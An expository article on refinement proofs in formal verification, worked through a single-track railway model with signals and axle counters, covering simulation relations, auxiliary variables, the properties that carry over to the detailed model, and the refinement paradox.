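# Refinement proofs between simple and detailed models, and what they leave to be trusted

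## Simple models, detailed models and what refinement means

Refinement is a relation between two models of the same system, one simple and one detailed. The detailed model refines the simple one if the simple model allows everything an observer could see the detailed model do. A refinement proof shows mathematically that this relation holds. People use such proofs for software, computer hardware and railway control, where the detailed description is too long to check by reading and the system can run in too many ways to test them all. They study the simple model until they are satisfied with it, then rely on the proof to apply what they learned to the detailed one.

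In a refinement proof, the simpler model is called the *abstract model* and the more detailed one the *concrete model*. The labels are relative, so the concrete model in one pair can be the abstract model in another. Abstract models can be short enough to read. Lamport (2026), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, reports that those engineers write in TLA+, a mathematical language for writing such models, are generally 200 to 2,000 lines long.

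### A railway section, modelled twice

When trains use a stretch of single track in both directions, two trains on it at once could meet head-on, so at most one may be there at a time. According to the trade magazine Rail Engineer, one of the main safety requirements of train control is that the system must prove a section clear of other traffic before a train gets authority to enter it.

The abstract model has one variable, the set of trains in the section, which starts empty. The only possible steps are a train entering when the set is empty and a train in the set leaving.

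This is already a complete *state-transition system*, made up of a set of states, one or more starting states, and a set of permitted steps between states. A state gives each variable a value. A *behaviour*, or trace, is a sequence of states that begins in a starting state and follows the permitted steps. With two trains, A and B, one behaviour begins {} → {A} → {} → {B}. In another, B goes first. No behaviour contains the state {A, B}. By convention, behaviours never end, and a system that stops repeats its last state forever.

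The concrete model has a signal and an axle counter at each end of the section. Axle counters are ordinary railway equipment. A sensor at each end counts the axles that pass, and the system declares the section clear when the count out equals the count in (Railway News, *What is an Axle Counter?*). The sensors detect nothing between them. In Siemens' commercial *Clearguard ACM 250*, the counting unit compares the two counts and sends "clear" or "occupied" to the interlocking, the logic that controls the signals.

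In the concrete model, a signal may turn green only if the count in equals the count out and the other signal is red. It turns red again as the first axle passes it. Trains pass only green signals, every train is shorter than the section and runs straight through, and each passing axle adds exactly one to the correct count. The model also records which train the axles belong to. A train with eight axles takes seventeen steps to get through, one for the signal turning green, eight for the axles entering and eight for the axles leaving.

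### What an observer can see

To compare the two models, someone has to decide which parts of a state are *observable* and which are *hidden*. Here the observable part is which trains are in the section, and the signals and counts are hidden. Drivers can see the signals, but the abstract model has none, so the comparison has to leave them out.

Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, use the example of a queue. Users see elements go in and come out, but the sequence waiting inside is hidden. They hold that a specification should constrain only the visible part, though hidden variables often make it easier to write. Some early researchers wanted to ban hidden variables from specifications. In *Hiding, Refinement, and Auxiliary Variables*, Lamport (2019) responds by asking readers to try specifying a first-in-first-out queue in English without mentioning what is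 in it.

When the counts and signals are hidden, an observer can see only two of the eight-axle train's seventeen steps, the first axle going in and the last one coming out. The other fifteen leave the set of trains unchanged. Lamport calls these stuttering steps, and comparisons between models ignore them. His example is a clock that shows hours, minutes and seconds, compared with one that shows only hours and minutes. The first takes sixty steps for every step of the second, and it would be silly to call it a wrong implementation for that reason.

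Another convention names the steps instead of looking at the states. In *Forward and Backward Simulations*, Lynch and Vaandrager (1994) label each step with an action, reserve one label for internal actions, and delete those from the record. For the eight-axle train, this leaves "A enters, A leaves".

### Specifications, safety and liveness

A *specification* is the top-level statement of what the system must do or must never do. Mathematically, it is the set of acceptable behaviours, and a system meets it if all the system's behaviours are in the set. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) call any set of behaviours a "property" and give exact definitions of two kinds.

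A *safety property* rules out something bad, such as two trains being in the section at once. If a behaviour violates a safety property, it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. Formally, let σ be a behaviour and σᵢ its first i states. A set of behaviours P is a safety property if, for every σ not in P, there is some i such that no behaviour starting with σᵢ is in P.

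A *liveness property* requires something good to happen eventually. For example, "every train waiting at a signal eventually enters the section" is a liveness property. No finite wait violates it, because the signal might still turn green. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be continued to a sequence in P.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a program that computes an answer should never stop with a wrong answer, which is safety, and should eventually stop, which is liveness. The railway needs both kinds too, because signals that stayed red forever would keep the section safe but let no trains through.

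No finite observation can show that a liveness property has been broken. Lamport concedes that liveness is useless in theory, because a program that is sure to finish may still take a billion years. He defends it as useful in practice because a program that never finishes will not finish soon enough, and working out why a program must finish helps people judge how long it will take.

### Refinement as inclusion

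With these pieces in place the definition is short. A concrete model C refines an abstract model A if every observable behaviour of C is also an observable behaviour of A:

Obs(C) ⊆ Obs(A)

Abadi and Lamport define refinement as inclusion between sets of sequences of visible states, and Lynch and Vaandrager use the same inclusion for sets of action sequences. "Implements" means the same as "refines", though according to Lamport people tend to say "refines" when the lower description is itself a specification and not executable code.

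The detailed, or concrete, model refines the simple, or abstract, one. The concrete model has more variables and steps, but it can have no observable behaviour that the abstract model lacks, and it often has fewer behaviours. Suppose the railway's designers add a rule to the concrete model that the western signal turns green first when trains are waiting at both ends. The abstract model lets either train go first, so the concrete model still refines it.

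Suppose a designer lets a signal turn green as soon as train A's first axle has been counted out of the section. Train B can then enter while most of train A is still inside. An observer sees {A} → {A, B}, which the abstract model does not allow, and one such behaviour is enough to make the refinement fail.

Meeting a specification and refining an abstract model are the same relation, since both require one set of behaviours to be contained in another. An abstract model can therefore serve as the specification.

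The inclusion makes sense only once people have agreed how to read the observable part of one model in terms of the other. Abadi and Lamport give the example of a register whose initial value is −3 in the higher-level specification and the bits 1111100 in the lower-level one. The two agree if the bits are read in ones' complement, an old convention for negative numbers, but not in two's complement, which nearly all modern computers use and in which the bits stand for −4. On the railway, likewise, somebody has to state which axle positions amount to "train A is in the section". Refinement proofs build on such a correspondence and usually work by matching single steps, because nobody can go through infinitely long behaviours one by one.

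### Why extra behaviours are safe, and when there are too many

An abstract model usually allows behaviours that the concrete model never shows, but these don't invalidate what we prove about the concrete model. If no behaviour of the abstract model puts two trains in the section, and every observable behaviour of the concrete model is also a behaviour of the abstract one, then the concrete model never puts two trains there either. The same reasoning works for any property that a single behaviour has or lacks regardless of the others, and we don't need to know which of the abstract model's behaviours the concrete model can produce.

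*Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, an introduction to a family of methods for analysing programs, presents the argument geometrically. Everything the program can do is a region, the abstraction is a larger region containing it, and the errors are a forbidden zone. If the larger region does not overlap the forbidden zone, neither does the smaller one.

Missing behaviours are another matter. If the abstract model leaves out even one thing that the concrete model can do, that may be the one that ends in a collision. Tests have this weakness, and so does any search that stops after a fixed number of steps, since an error may come later. A *sound abstraction* is an abstract model that omits no behaviour of the concrete model relevant to the property in question. (The term has a stricter sense in research on automated planning. Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025), in *Using Large Language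 Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, draw on a framework in which the steps of a sound abstraction must match the detailed model in both directions.)

A model in which anything can happen is a sound abstraction of every system, but nobody can prove anything useful from it. A less extreme abstraction of the railway keeps the signals but drops the axle counts, so that a signal may turn green at any time. This model allows every behaviour of the concrete model, but it also allows one in which A enters, a signal turns green, and B enters. Anyone who checks it will find two trains in the section, a failure that cannot happen in the concrete model. Such a false alarm is called a *spurious counterexample*. It endangers no one, but it blocks the proof, and somebody has to work out that it is false.

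The extra behaviours therefore make the model less precise, and removing them requires more detail. Restoring the axle counts gets rid of the alarm but adds states to examine. How much detail to keep depends on the property. The spare model, which contains only a set of trains, is precise enough to show that two trains never share the section, but it can't be used to work out how long a train will wait.

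### The stack and its two ends

Getting from a sentence that people can judge to a machine that runs usually takes more than one pair of models. Abadi and Lamport describe systems with specifications at many levels, from their highest-level properties down to microcode and circuitry. Each level refines the one above it, and the proofs can be chained. If C refines B and B refines A, then C refines A, because a subset of a subset is also a subset of the original set. A full stack for the railway might look like this.

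| Level | In the railway example | What ties it to the level above |
|---|---|---|
| What people want | Trains do not collide | |
| Specification | Never more than one train in the section | Human judgement, no proof |
| Abstract model | The set of trains in the section | Proof |
| Concrete model | Signals and axle counts | Refinement proof |
| Lowest-level model | The control program, its processor and the pulses from the sensors | Refinement proof |
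| Physical system | Rails, wheels, sensors and lamps | Assumption and testing, no proof |

A project may also stop at the axle counts, which are then its *lowest-level model*, the most detailed one in the hierarchy. Wherever it stops, there is no proof that the simplest model captures the intended requirements or that the lowest-level model matches the real system.

The top-level specification may fail to capture what people want. Lamport warns that a correctness proof establishes only the property someone chose to write down. For example, a rule allowing only one train per section of track rules out head-on collisions between trains in that section, but it doesn't prevent a train from hitting a lorry stuck on a level crossing.

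The lowest-level model may not fit the physical system. Models of digital circuits treat a bit as jumping from 0 to 1, but the voltage that represents it has to pass through every value in between. Lamport points out that chip designers have to build the hardware so that this simplification does no harm. The railway model similarly assumes that each axle adds exactly one to the count. If the entry sensor misses one axle of an eight-axle train, the entry count will be seven. When the seventh axle leaves, the entry and exit counts will match, and a signal may turn green with the last axle still in the section, even though every proof in the stack is correct.

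The *trusted computing base* is everything whose error could make a proved guarantee false in practice. It includes both unproved ends of the stack, which is the basis for the objection that refinement only pushes trust downwards. It also includes the software that checks the proofs, since a faulty checker could accept an invalid proof.

People also have to check the correspondence between the levels, which is easier to overlook. If it maps every state of the signals and counters to "the section is empty", then any signalling scheme refines the abstract model, even one with all signals green. Lamport constructs an equally useless case from an algorithm that keeps two processes from using a shared resource at the same time. His deliberately bad correspondence maps every run of the algorithm to one in which neither process ever tries to use the resource. He concludes that people should examine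 the correspondence as carefully as the specification.

The models in the middle of the stack are not in the trusted computing base, apart from the correspondences that run through them. If the concrete model of the signals contains a mistake, either a proof above or below it fails, or the mistake doesn't affect what the top-level statement guarantees about the lowest-level model.

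## Simulation relations and refinement mappings

The inclusion Obs(C) ⊆ Obs(A) covers every behaviour of the concrete model, and each behaviour is infinitely long. The railway section has infinitely many behaviours, since trains can keep arriving in any order. To prove the inclusion, people state which abstract states correspond to each concrete state, then check that every step of the concrete model preserves that correspondence. Griffioen and Vaandrager, in *A Theory of Normed Simulations*, say the method is useful mainly because it replaces reasoning about whole runs with reasoning about states and transitions. A model may also have infinitely many steps, but they usually fall into a few kinds, and each kind needs only one argument.

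The idea of simulation between programs dates from the early 1970s. Milner (1971), in *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs*, defined a simulation relation and gave a technique for proving it, by analogy with Robert Floyd's technique for proving programs correct. Davide Sangiorgi, in a 2009 history quoted in *where simulation came from* (2025), credits Milner with "decisive progress" in the 1970s towards bisimulation, in which each of two models can match the other's steps. In 1972 Tony Hoare published a paper on proving data representations correct. Lynch and Vaandrager cite Milner's and Hoare's papers as sources on data refinement, in which programmers replace an abstract mathematical structure with a concrete one that is easier to implement.

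### Refinement mappings

The simplest correspondence is a function that assigns one abstract state to each concrete state. Abadi and Lamport describe a model by its states, its starting states, its permitted steps and a supplementary property, which usually expresses liveness. A function f from the states of C to the states of A is a refinement mapping if it meets four conditions:

- R1. f leaves the observable part of every state unchanged.
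- R2. If s is a starting state of C, then f(s) is a starting state of A.
- R3. If C has a step from s to t, then A has a step from f(s) to f(t), or f(s) = f(t).
- R4. f turns every behaviour of C into a sequence that satisfies A's supplementary property.

If such a function exists, C refines A. Applying f to each state in any behaviour of C gives a sequence that starts correctly by R2, follows A's steps by R3 and satisfies the supplementary property by R4. R1 ensures that an observer cannot tell this sequence from the original behaviour.

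R1 to R3 concern single states or pairs of states. R4 concerns whole behaviours, but local methods are often enough to prove it too. When the abstract model has no liveness requirements, as in the railway example, R4 holds automatically.

### The railway check in full

In the concrete railway model, let I and O be the counts of axles entering and leaving the section. For each train t with nₜ axles, let xₜ be the number of its axles that have entered the section on the current trip, and yₜ the number that have left it. At the start, both signals are red, and I, O and every xₜ and yₜ are zero. The model has five kinds of step.

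| Step | When it can happen | What changes | Set of trains in the section |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signal turns green | I = O and the other signal is red | The signal | Same |
| First axle of t enters | The signal facing t is green and xₜ = 0 | I and xₜ rise by 1; the signal turns red | Gains t |
| Another axle of t enters | 0 < xₜ < nₜ | I and xₜ rise by 1 | Same |
| An axle of t leaves, not the last | xₜ = nₜ and yₜ < nₜ − 1 | O and yₜ rise by 1 | Same |
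| Last axle of t leaves | xₜ = nₜ and yₜ = nₜ − 1 | O rises by 1; xₜ and yₜ return to 0 | Loses t |

Train t is in the section from the moment its first axle goes in until its last comes out, which is exactly when xₜ > 0. The mapping is therefore

f(s) = {t : xₜ > 0 in state s}.

R1 allows only this choice of f, because the abstract model has no hidden variables. R2 holds because every xₜ starts at zero, so f maps every initial state to the empty set.

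Three of the five kinds of step leave the set unchanged, which R3 allows. When the last axle leaves, t drops out of the set, and the abstract model lets any train in the set leave. When the first axle enters, t joins the set, which the abstract model allows only when the set is empty. But the condition for this step requires only a green signal, not an empty section. In a state where a signal is green while half of train A is inside, train B can enter, and R3 fails.

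The concrete model never reaches that state, but this needs a proof. The tool for it is an *invariant*, a statement that holds in every state the model can reach. Here it has four parts:

1. I − O equals the sum of xₜ − yₜ over all trains, so the counters agree with the axles in the section.
2. For each train, either xₜ = yₜ = 0 or yₜ < xₜ, so a train in the section has at least one axle there.
3. If a signal is green, then I = O.
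4. The two signals are never both green.

Suppose a signal is green. Then I = O by part 3, so the sum in part 1 is zero. None of its terms is negative by part 2, so every term is zero, which by part 2 implies xₜ = 0 for every train. The section is therefore empty whenever a signal is green, and R3 holds for the first axle.

We still have to prove the invariant, again by looking at single steps. All four parts hold at the start. Suppose they hold before a step.

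- Part 1 survives because an entering axle adds one to both sides and a leaving axle takes one from both. When the last axle leaves, the train's own term drops from nₜ − (nₜ − 1) = 1 to 0.
- Part 2 survives because no axle leaves before all have entered, and both numbers return to zero together.
- Part 4 survives because a signal turns green only while the other is red.
- Part 3 survives a signal turning green, since that requires I = O. When a first axle enters, its signal turns red, and by part 4 the other was red already. Every other axle step needs a train with xₜ > 0, and no signal is green while there is one.

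This completes the refinement proof, and each assumption is needed in a specific part of it. Part 1 fails if a sensor misses an axle. Part 2 fails if a train is longer than the section, because all the axles that have entered may have left while more are still to come. Part 3 fails for the faulty design that lets a signal turn green once train A's first axle has left, so a failed proof also shows where the mistake is.

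Lynch and Vaandrager observe that, in practice, people almost always prove a collection of invariants first, often in several batches, and then use them to match the steps. According to Griffioen and Vaandrager, the user has to find invariants that are strong enough, though powerful heuristics can help.

### Forward simulation

Sometimes no function can map each concrete state to the right abstract state. In an example from Abadi and Lamport, the abstract model keeps a hidden three-bit clock and displays only its lowest bit, while the concrete model stores only one bit, which alternates between 0 and 1. When the display shows 0, the hidden clock could be at 0, 2, 4 or 6, so the concrete state doesn't determine the clock's value.

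A simulation relation gets round this by letting one concrete state correspond to several abstract ones. Write s ~ u when concrete state s corresponds to abstract state u. In Lynch and Vaandrager's definition, the relation is a *forward simulation* if:

- F1. Every starting state of C corresponds to at least one starting state of A.
- F2. If s ~ u and C has a step from s to s′, then A can get from u to some u′ with s′ ~ u′, by zero or more steps that show an observer the same actions as the concrete step.

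For the clock, let each displayed bit correspond to all four clock values that end in it. One tick from any of these values leads to one that ends in the other bit, so F2 holds.

The proof that a forward simulation implies trace inclusion is by induction along the behaviour. Take any behaviour of C, with states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. F1 gives a starting state u₀ of A with s₀ ~ u₀. Suppose we have built a run of A that ends in uₙ, with sₙ ~ uₙ, and shows the same actions as C's behaviour up to sₙ. By F2, A can get from uₙ to some uₙ₊₁ with sₙ₊₁ ~ uₙ₊₁, showing the same actions as C's step from sₙ to sₙ₊₁. Adding these steps extends the run without changing its earlier part, so the construction also works for infinite behaviours. Every trace of C is therefore a trace of A.

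Another remedy is to keep the function and enlarge the concrete model. A *history variable* records something about the past without affecting what the model does. If the concrete clock also counts its ticks modulo eight, a function can compute the abstract clock's state from the count. Lynch and Vaandrager proved that the two remedies are equally strong: there is a forward simulation from C to A exactly when C can be given a history variable so that the enlarged model has a refinement mapping to A.

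### Invisible steps

The abstract railway model matches fifteen of an eight-axle train's seventeen steps by doing nothing. The clause f(s) = f(t) in R3 permits this, as do the words "zero or more steps" in F2.

Sometimes the abstract model needs more steps than the concrete one. Abadi and Lamport compare two clocks with visible minutes and hidden seconds, an abstract one that advances one second at a time and a concrete one that advances ten. The abstract clock must take fifty-nine hidden steps for each visible one. F2 allows this, but whoever does the proof has to supply a whole sequence of abstract steps, and so has to reason about sequences, which the method was supposed to avoid. Griffioen and Vaandrager found that people handle this easily on paper but that it is cumbersome in a theorem prover.

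Their remedy is a *norm*, a value that measures how far the abstract model is from matching a given concrete step. At each point the abstract model may do nothing (if the concrete step is invisible), make the matching step, or make one hidden step that lowers the norm. The norm's values are ordered so that they cannot decrease forever, so the hidden steps must end. Each check now involves at most one abstract step, and under some further assumptions a computer can decide whether a proposed relation and norm pass, which is impossible in general for the definition with sequences. Griffioen and Vaandrager had the idea while formalising a correctness proof for part of FireWire, a standard for connecting computers and other devices.

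R1 to R3 also accept a concrete program that loops forever in invisible steps, even if the abstract program always delivers an answer. Schellhorn, in *Verification of ASM Refinements Using Generalized Forward Simulation*, matches blocks of m abstract steps with blocks of n concrete ones, and guards against such loops by requiring some quantity to decrease whenever the concrete model moves and the abstract one does not. Schellhorn used the method on a Prolog compiler, whose proof has nine refinements. One of them matches two steps with three, and in the most complex ones the block sizes depend on the data. The decreasing quantity in this proof was usually easy to find, and was often the size of some data structure.

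### When the abstract model chooses first

Refinement can hold when no forward simulation exists. Suppose a new abstract railway model has a hidden timetable. It begins in one of two starting states, "A goes first" or "B goes first", and only the named train may enter. The concrete model has a single starting state, from which either train may enter. For simplicity, this example covers both models only up to the first entry.

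An observer of the concrete model sees either A or B enter. The abstract model allows both outcomes, so refinement holds, but there is no forward simulation. F1 requires the concrete starting state to correspond to at least one abstract starting state, say "A goes first". The concrete model can then let B in, which the abstract model cannot match from "A goes first". Choosing "B goes first" fails in the same way, and relating the concrete state to both doesn't help, because F2 has to hold for every corresponding pair.

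This is the shape of an example in Lynch and Vaandrager. The abstract model has committed itself before the concrete model has decided, and a proof that works forwards has to guess. A *backward simulation* works from the end of the run instead:

- B1. Every state of C corresponds to at least one state of A.
- B2. Every abstract state that corresponds to a starting state of C is a starting state of A.
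- B3. If C has a step from s to s′ and s′ ~ u′, then there is some u with s ~ u from which A can reach u′ while showing the same actions.

Let the concrete starting state correspond to both timetables, and let each concrete state after a train has entered correspond to the abstract state in which the same train has entered. B1 and B2 hold. For B3, suppose train A has just entered. The abstract state before that was "A goes first", which corresponds to the concrete starting state. The same argument applies to train B, so the repair works.

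For a finite run, the proof of trace inclusion is the earlier induction in reverse. B1 gives an abstract state for the last concrete state, B3 extends the match back one step at a time, and B2 ensures that the abstract run begins in a starting state. An infinite run has no last state, so the proof needs a further condition, such as each concrete state corresponding to only finitely many abstract ones. Without such a condition, trace inclusion can fail for infinite runs. In another of Lynch and Vaandrager's examples, the concrete model repeats an action forever, while the abstract model picks a number at the start and repeats the action at most that many times. A backward simulation exists, and each finite run has a match, but the infinite run has none.

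*Prophecy variables* do the same job inside the concrete model. In the railway example, we can add a variable p that holds A or B from the start, and let a train enter first only if p holds its name. We then get a refinement mapping by sending the starting state with p = A to "A goes first" and the one with p = B to "B goes first". Adding p doesn't rule out any observable behavior, because for each train that might enter first, some value of p permits it. Abadi and Lamport give the exact conditions for this. For every step and every prophecy value after it, some prophecy value before the step must lead to that value, and each original state must have at least one prophecy value and only finitely many. In a note on their paper, Lamport recalls that the idea came from a simple example by a colleague, Jim Saxe, which history variables could not handle.

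Early choices also occur outside toy examples. Lamport mentions one in Herlihy and Wing's paper on objects shared by concurrent processes. Still, in 1994 Lynch and Vaandrager reported only a few practical uses of backward simulations and prophecy variables, but extensive use of forward simulations and history variables. History and prophecy variables are together called *auxiliary variables*. *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (2017), a guide for engineers, replaces the original prophecy variables with new versions because the originals had proved "very difficult to use in practice".

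### Is there always a mapping to find?

If someone fails to find a refinement mapping, either the refinement is false or the search was not good enough. A *completeness theorem* states when a true refinement must have a proof of a given kind. Abadi and Lamport's theorem applies when C refines A, C is machine closed, and A has finite invisible nondeterminism and is internally continuous. Under these conditions, one can add a history variable to C, and then a prophecy variable to the result, so that a refinement mapping to A exists.

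*Machine closure* means that C's supplementary property rules out no finite run that C's steps allow. A railway model lacks it if, for example, the steps let trains come and go freely but the supplementary property forbids two trains at once. This model refines the abstract one, but a stepwise check fails at the step from {A} to {A, B} because R3 does not use the supplementary property.

*Finite invisible nondeterminism* means that any finite stretch of observable behaviour is compatible with only finitely many hidden histories of A. The condition fails, for example, if A starts with an arbitrary hidden number, then counts up on a display and stops no later than that number. Suppose C only counts up, and its supplementary property requires it to stop eventually. Both models produce the same displays, but a prophecy variable for C would have to predict the hidden number from infinitely many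 candidates. The definition of a prophecy variable forbids this because such a variable can change the model's behaviour. If a counter that may run forever is given a prophecy of the number at which it will stop, it can no longer run forever.

*Internal continuity* means that whenever A forbids a complete behaviour, the observable part, which may be infinite, and some finite portion of the complete behaviour are enough to show that it is forbidden. Suppose A has a hidden flag, set at the start, which must be true in runs that stop counting and false in runs that never stop. A forbids a run that counts forever with the flag set to true, but it allows the run's observable part and every finite portion of the run, so A is not internally continuous. Abadi and Lamport show that adding their kinds of auxiliary variables to a plain counter cannot produce a refinement mapping to this A.

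For safety properties, Abadi and Lamport show that people can always write the two models so that the theorem's conditions hold, and a mapping then exists. They left open what can be said about liveness in general. But the theorem gives no method for finding a usable mapping. In its proof, the history variable stores the entire past, the prophecy variable holds a guess at a matching piece of abstract behaviour, and the argument that a guess always exists relies on the refinement that a verifier would be trying to prove. In practice people look for something much smaller, like the set of trains with xₜ > 0.

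Hesselink (2014), in *Eternity Variables to Prove Simulation of Specifications*, removed two of the conditions and weakened the third. An *eternity variable* takes an arbitrary value before the run begins and never changes. The verifier states a constraint relating this value to the states, and discards any run that violates it. To justify this, the verifier has to prove that every behaviour of the original model has at least one value that satisfies the constraint throughout. For the counter that must stop, the value m is the final count, and the constraint is that the current count never exceeds m and equals m once the counter has stopped. The variable can have infinitely many possible values, so Hesselink needs neither finite invisible nondeterminism nor machine closure. Hesselink wanted to allow this because a prophecy might concern the sequence number of a database transaction, and a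 specification should not limit how many transactions there can be.

Hesselink replaces internal continuity with *preservation of quiescence*, which requires that whenever the concrete model may stop and repeat its current state forever, the abstract model may do so too. An earlier version of the theorem lacked this requirement and was wrong. Hesselink noticed the error a few weeks before the conference, when the proceedings were already in print. The method also has a drawback, because the proof that every behaviour has a suitable value is again about whole behaviours rather than single steps.

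### Composing proofs

Inclusion of behaviours is transitive, and so are the step-by-step proofs. If f is a refinement mapping from C to B and g is one from B to A, then applying f and then g gives a refinement mapping from C to A. Both functions take starting states to starting states. A step of C becomes a step of B or no change under f, and g turns that into a step of A or no change. Neither function alters the observable part. Since f turns behaviours of C into behaviours of B, R4 for g applies to them.

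Forward simulations compose in the same way. The composed relation relates s to w if some state u in the middle model satisfies s ~ u and u ~ w. When C takes a step, B matches it with a finite sequence of steps, and A matches each of those in turn. Lynch and Vaandrager prove the same for backward simulations and for versions that use invariants. Among the hybrids, the exception is backward-forward simulations restricted to finitely many corresponding sets, which do not always compose.

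Because refinement composes, a team working with a hierarchy of models can prove refinement between each pair of neighbouring models separately, using whichever technique suits that pair. If a model in the middle changes, the team needs to rework only the proofs on either side of it. The composed mapping also translates the lowest-level model's states directly into states of the specification.

### Why the observable part has to stay fixed

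Without R1, the useless mapping that sends every state to "the section is empty" would qualify as a refinement mapping for any signalling scheme. It meets R2 because the abstract model starts empty, R3 because f(s) = f(t) for every step from s to t, and R4 because the abstract model has no supplementary property to violate.

Relations have the same weakness, though it looks milder. Hesselink points out that enlarging a simulation always gives another simulation, so the mere existence of one "does not imply much". The relation that pairs every concrete state with every abstract state is a simulation whenever the abstract model has any behaviour at all. Hesselink therefore proves that refinement is equivalent to the existence of a simulation in which corresponding states always look the same to an observer. Schellhorn similarly requires the formula linking the two models to imply the agreed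 similarity between their states. In B and Event-B, two methods for developing systems by refinement, this formula is the gluing invariant. In Lynch and Vaandrager's definitions, action labels serve this purpose, because the abstract steps must show the same actions as the concrete step.

These conditions exclude the crude cases, but somebody still has to decide which part of the concrete model is observable, and a plausible decision can be wrong. For example, a designer might count a train as "in the section" only while all its axles are inside. In one version of the faulty scheme, a signal may turn green as soon as the first axle of the latest train to enter has come out. Train A then leaves the set when its first axle comes out, and train B joins only when its last axle has gone in. The set never holds two trains, so the faulty scheme refines the abstract model. The proof is valid, but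 B can still run head-on into the part of A that remains in the section.

An auditor therefore has to read the definition of "in the section" along with the rule that only one train may be there. The invariants and the hidden part of the mapping don't need the same scrutiny, because a mistake in them can make a check fail but cannot make a false refinement pass.

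## Which properties carry over to the detailed model

Suppose an auditor has read the abstract railway model and the definition of "in the section", and accepts the refinement proof. Any property P that all the abstract model's behaviours have then carries over to the concrete model, which the auditor need not read:

If Obs(C) ⊆ Obs(A) and Obs(A) ⊆ P, then Obs(C) ⊆ P.

P can be a safety or liveness property, though for liveness the inclusion has to cover infinite behaviours. Lynch and Vaandrager prove that inclusion of finite behaviours implies inclusion of infinite ones if the abstract model has finite invisible nondeterminism.

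A bad refinement mapping can make the conclusion worthless, as with the mapping that sends every state to "the section is empty". Manolios's *A Compositional Theory of Refinement for Branching Time* gives another example, in which a system that produces the natural numbers refines one that produces the primes, because the mapping sends i to the ith prime. A mapping that only hides the concrete model's extra variables avoids this problem, because statements about the remaining variables mean the same in both models.

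Statements about the next step don't carry over when the concrete model takes extra steps. In the abstract model, train A leaves the section in the step after it enters. In the concrete model, an eight-axle train takes fourteen more steps after entering before the step that clears the section. Logics for this kind of refinement therefore leave out the "next" operator.

Liveness failures in the abstract model, like safety failures, may be spurious. Grumberg (2022), in *2-Valued and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement in Model Checking*, uses a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. If the abstract model merges green and yellow into one state, "go", it can stay in "go" forever, even though the real light always returns to red.

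### Properties of choices

Some properties concern the choices available at a state, which a single behaviour cannot show. Branching-time logics express these properties with the phrases "on every path from here" and "on some path from here". Their *universal fragment* allows only "on every path", and allows "not" only in front of basic facts about a state, because denying that something holds on every path is the same as saying that it fails on some path.

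Trace inclusion doesn't preserve every property in the universal fragment. The abstract railway model with a hidden timetable starts either in "A goes first" or in "B goes first". Each starting state satisfies the statement "either A enters first on every path from here, or B does". Every concrete behaviour is also an abstract one, but the concrete model has a single starting state from which either train may enter first, so the statement is false there.

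A forward simulation is enough to carry over claims about every path, including nested ones. If concrete state s corresponds to abstract state u, then every path from s has a matching path from u, which we can build one step at a time. A claim that holds on every path from u therefore holds on every path from s. For nested claims, we apply this argument to the innermost claim first and work outwards. Grumberg states the theorem for simulations that match each concrete step with one abstract step and relate only states with the same basic facts. Manolios proves a version for models with extra steps. It covers only claims that don't use "next", and it requires every infinite concrete path to match an infinite abstract one. The timetable example has no forward simulation, so it doesn't contradict the theorem.

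### A system that does nothing

A railway whose signals stay red forever refines the abstract model, because its only observable behaviour is an empty section that stays empty, which the abstract model allows. A system that does nothing also refines any other specification that only forbids behaviour, provided the specification permits the system to stop. In Lynch and Vaandrager's setting, an automaton with no steps has only the empty trace, which is a trace of every automaton.

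Manolios showed that machines that deadlock could satisfy a published definition of correctness for pipelined processors, which work on several instructions at once. Simulation alone doesn't catch deadlock either. According to slides from RWTH Aachen's *Model checking* course, a finite path may be simulated by the beginning of an infinite one. A concrete state with no next step has nothing to match, so it passes the check.

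The auditor therefore has to check whether the abstract model requires progress. If it requires every waiting train to enter eventually, and the refinement proof covers that requirement, the concrete model has the property too. Otherwise someone has to prove progress separately. On the railway, they could assume that trains keep moving and show that the section eventually clears, because the number of axle movements remaining for a train t in the section, 2nₜ − xₜ − yₜ, falls with every axle step.

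That still doesn't guarantee that every train gets through. When trains are waiting at both ends, the western signal turns green first, so a steady stream from the west can keep an eastern train waiting forever. The safety proof holds under this rule, but a proof that every waiting train eventually enters would fail. To guarantee entry, the designers would need another rule, such as taking turns.

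### Things that should remain possible

In the abstract railway model, either train can enter an empty section. Suppose train B always comes from the east, and in the concrete model the eastern signal never turns green. Refinement still holds, but B can never enter, so an auditor who concludes from the abstract model that it can will be wrong.

Requirements of this kind matter in practice because an operator may want to know that staff can bring a system back to a safe state whatever has happened, without requiring every run to return there. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, discuss a similar requirement, that some run from each starting state terminates. No property of single behaviours expresses this requirement. The nearest substitute, that every run terminates, is stronger.

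One concrete run that reaches X from the starting state is enough to show that the concrete model can do so. It is harder to prove that X is reachable from every state the system can get into. One way is to prove that the concrete model can also match the abstract model's steps. *Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994) defines an exact abstraction, in which a property is true of one model exactly when it is true of the other. Clarke, Grumberg and Long found that requiring exactness generally left very little room for simplification.

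A three-valued model keeps two sets of abstract steps, those the concrete model might be able to take and those it certainly can. Claims about every path use the first set, claims about some path use the second, and the answer is true, false or unknown. A true or false answer carries over to the concrete model for any formula of the logic, while "unknown" means that the abstract model needs more detail. *Automatic Abstraction* reports that building such a model takes no more computation than building an ordinary abstraction.

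### The refinement paradox

An abstract program with a secret bit h may output 0, 1 or the value of h. An observer who sees a 0 learns nothing for certain about h, because the program could have output 0 whatever the value of h. A concrete program that always outputs h refines the abstract one, because it only removes some of the choices, but it reveals the secret.

Written out as pairs (secret, output), the runs are:

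- abstract: (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1)
- concrete: (0,0), (1,1)

The abstract program kept the secret because the runs (0,1) and (1,0) were possible. Refinement allows the concrete program to drop them.

The example comes from Clarkson and Schneider. *The Shadow Knows* (Morgan, 2007) gives a version in which "choose v from T" becomes "set v to h", and cites a 1988 paper by Jacob for the underlying problem. The problem became known as the refinement paradox because people expect refinement to preserve desirable properties.

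One response is that the abstract program was never secure. *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* (2003) quotes Bill Roscoe's remark that it would take "a high order of sophistry" to call a process secure if it is allowed to behave insecurely. Lecture notes from the University of Oregon support this with a program whose public output may be either the secret or a random number. Someone who runs it many times can work out the secret, because it comes up more often than any other value.

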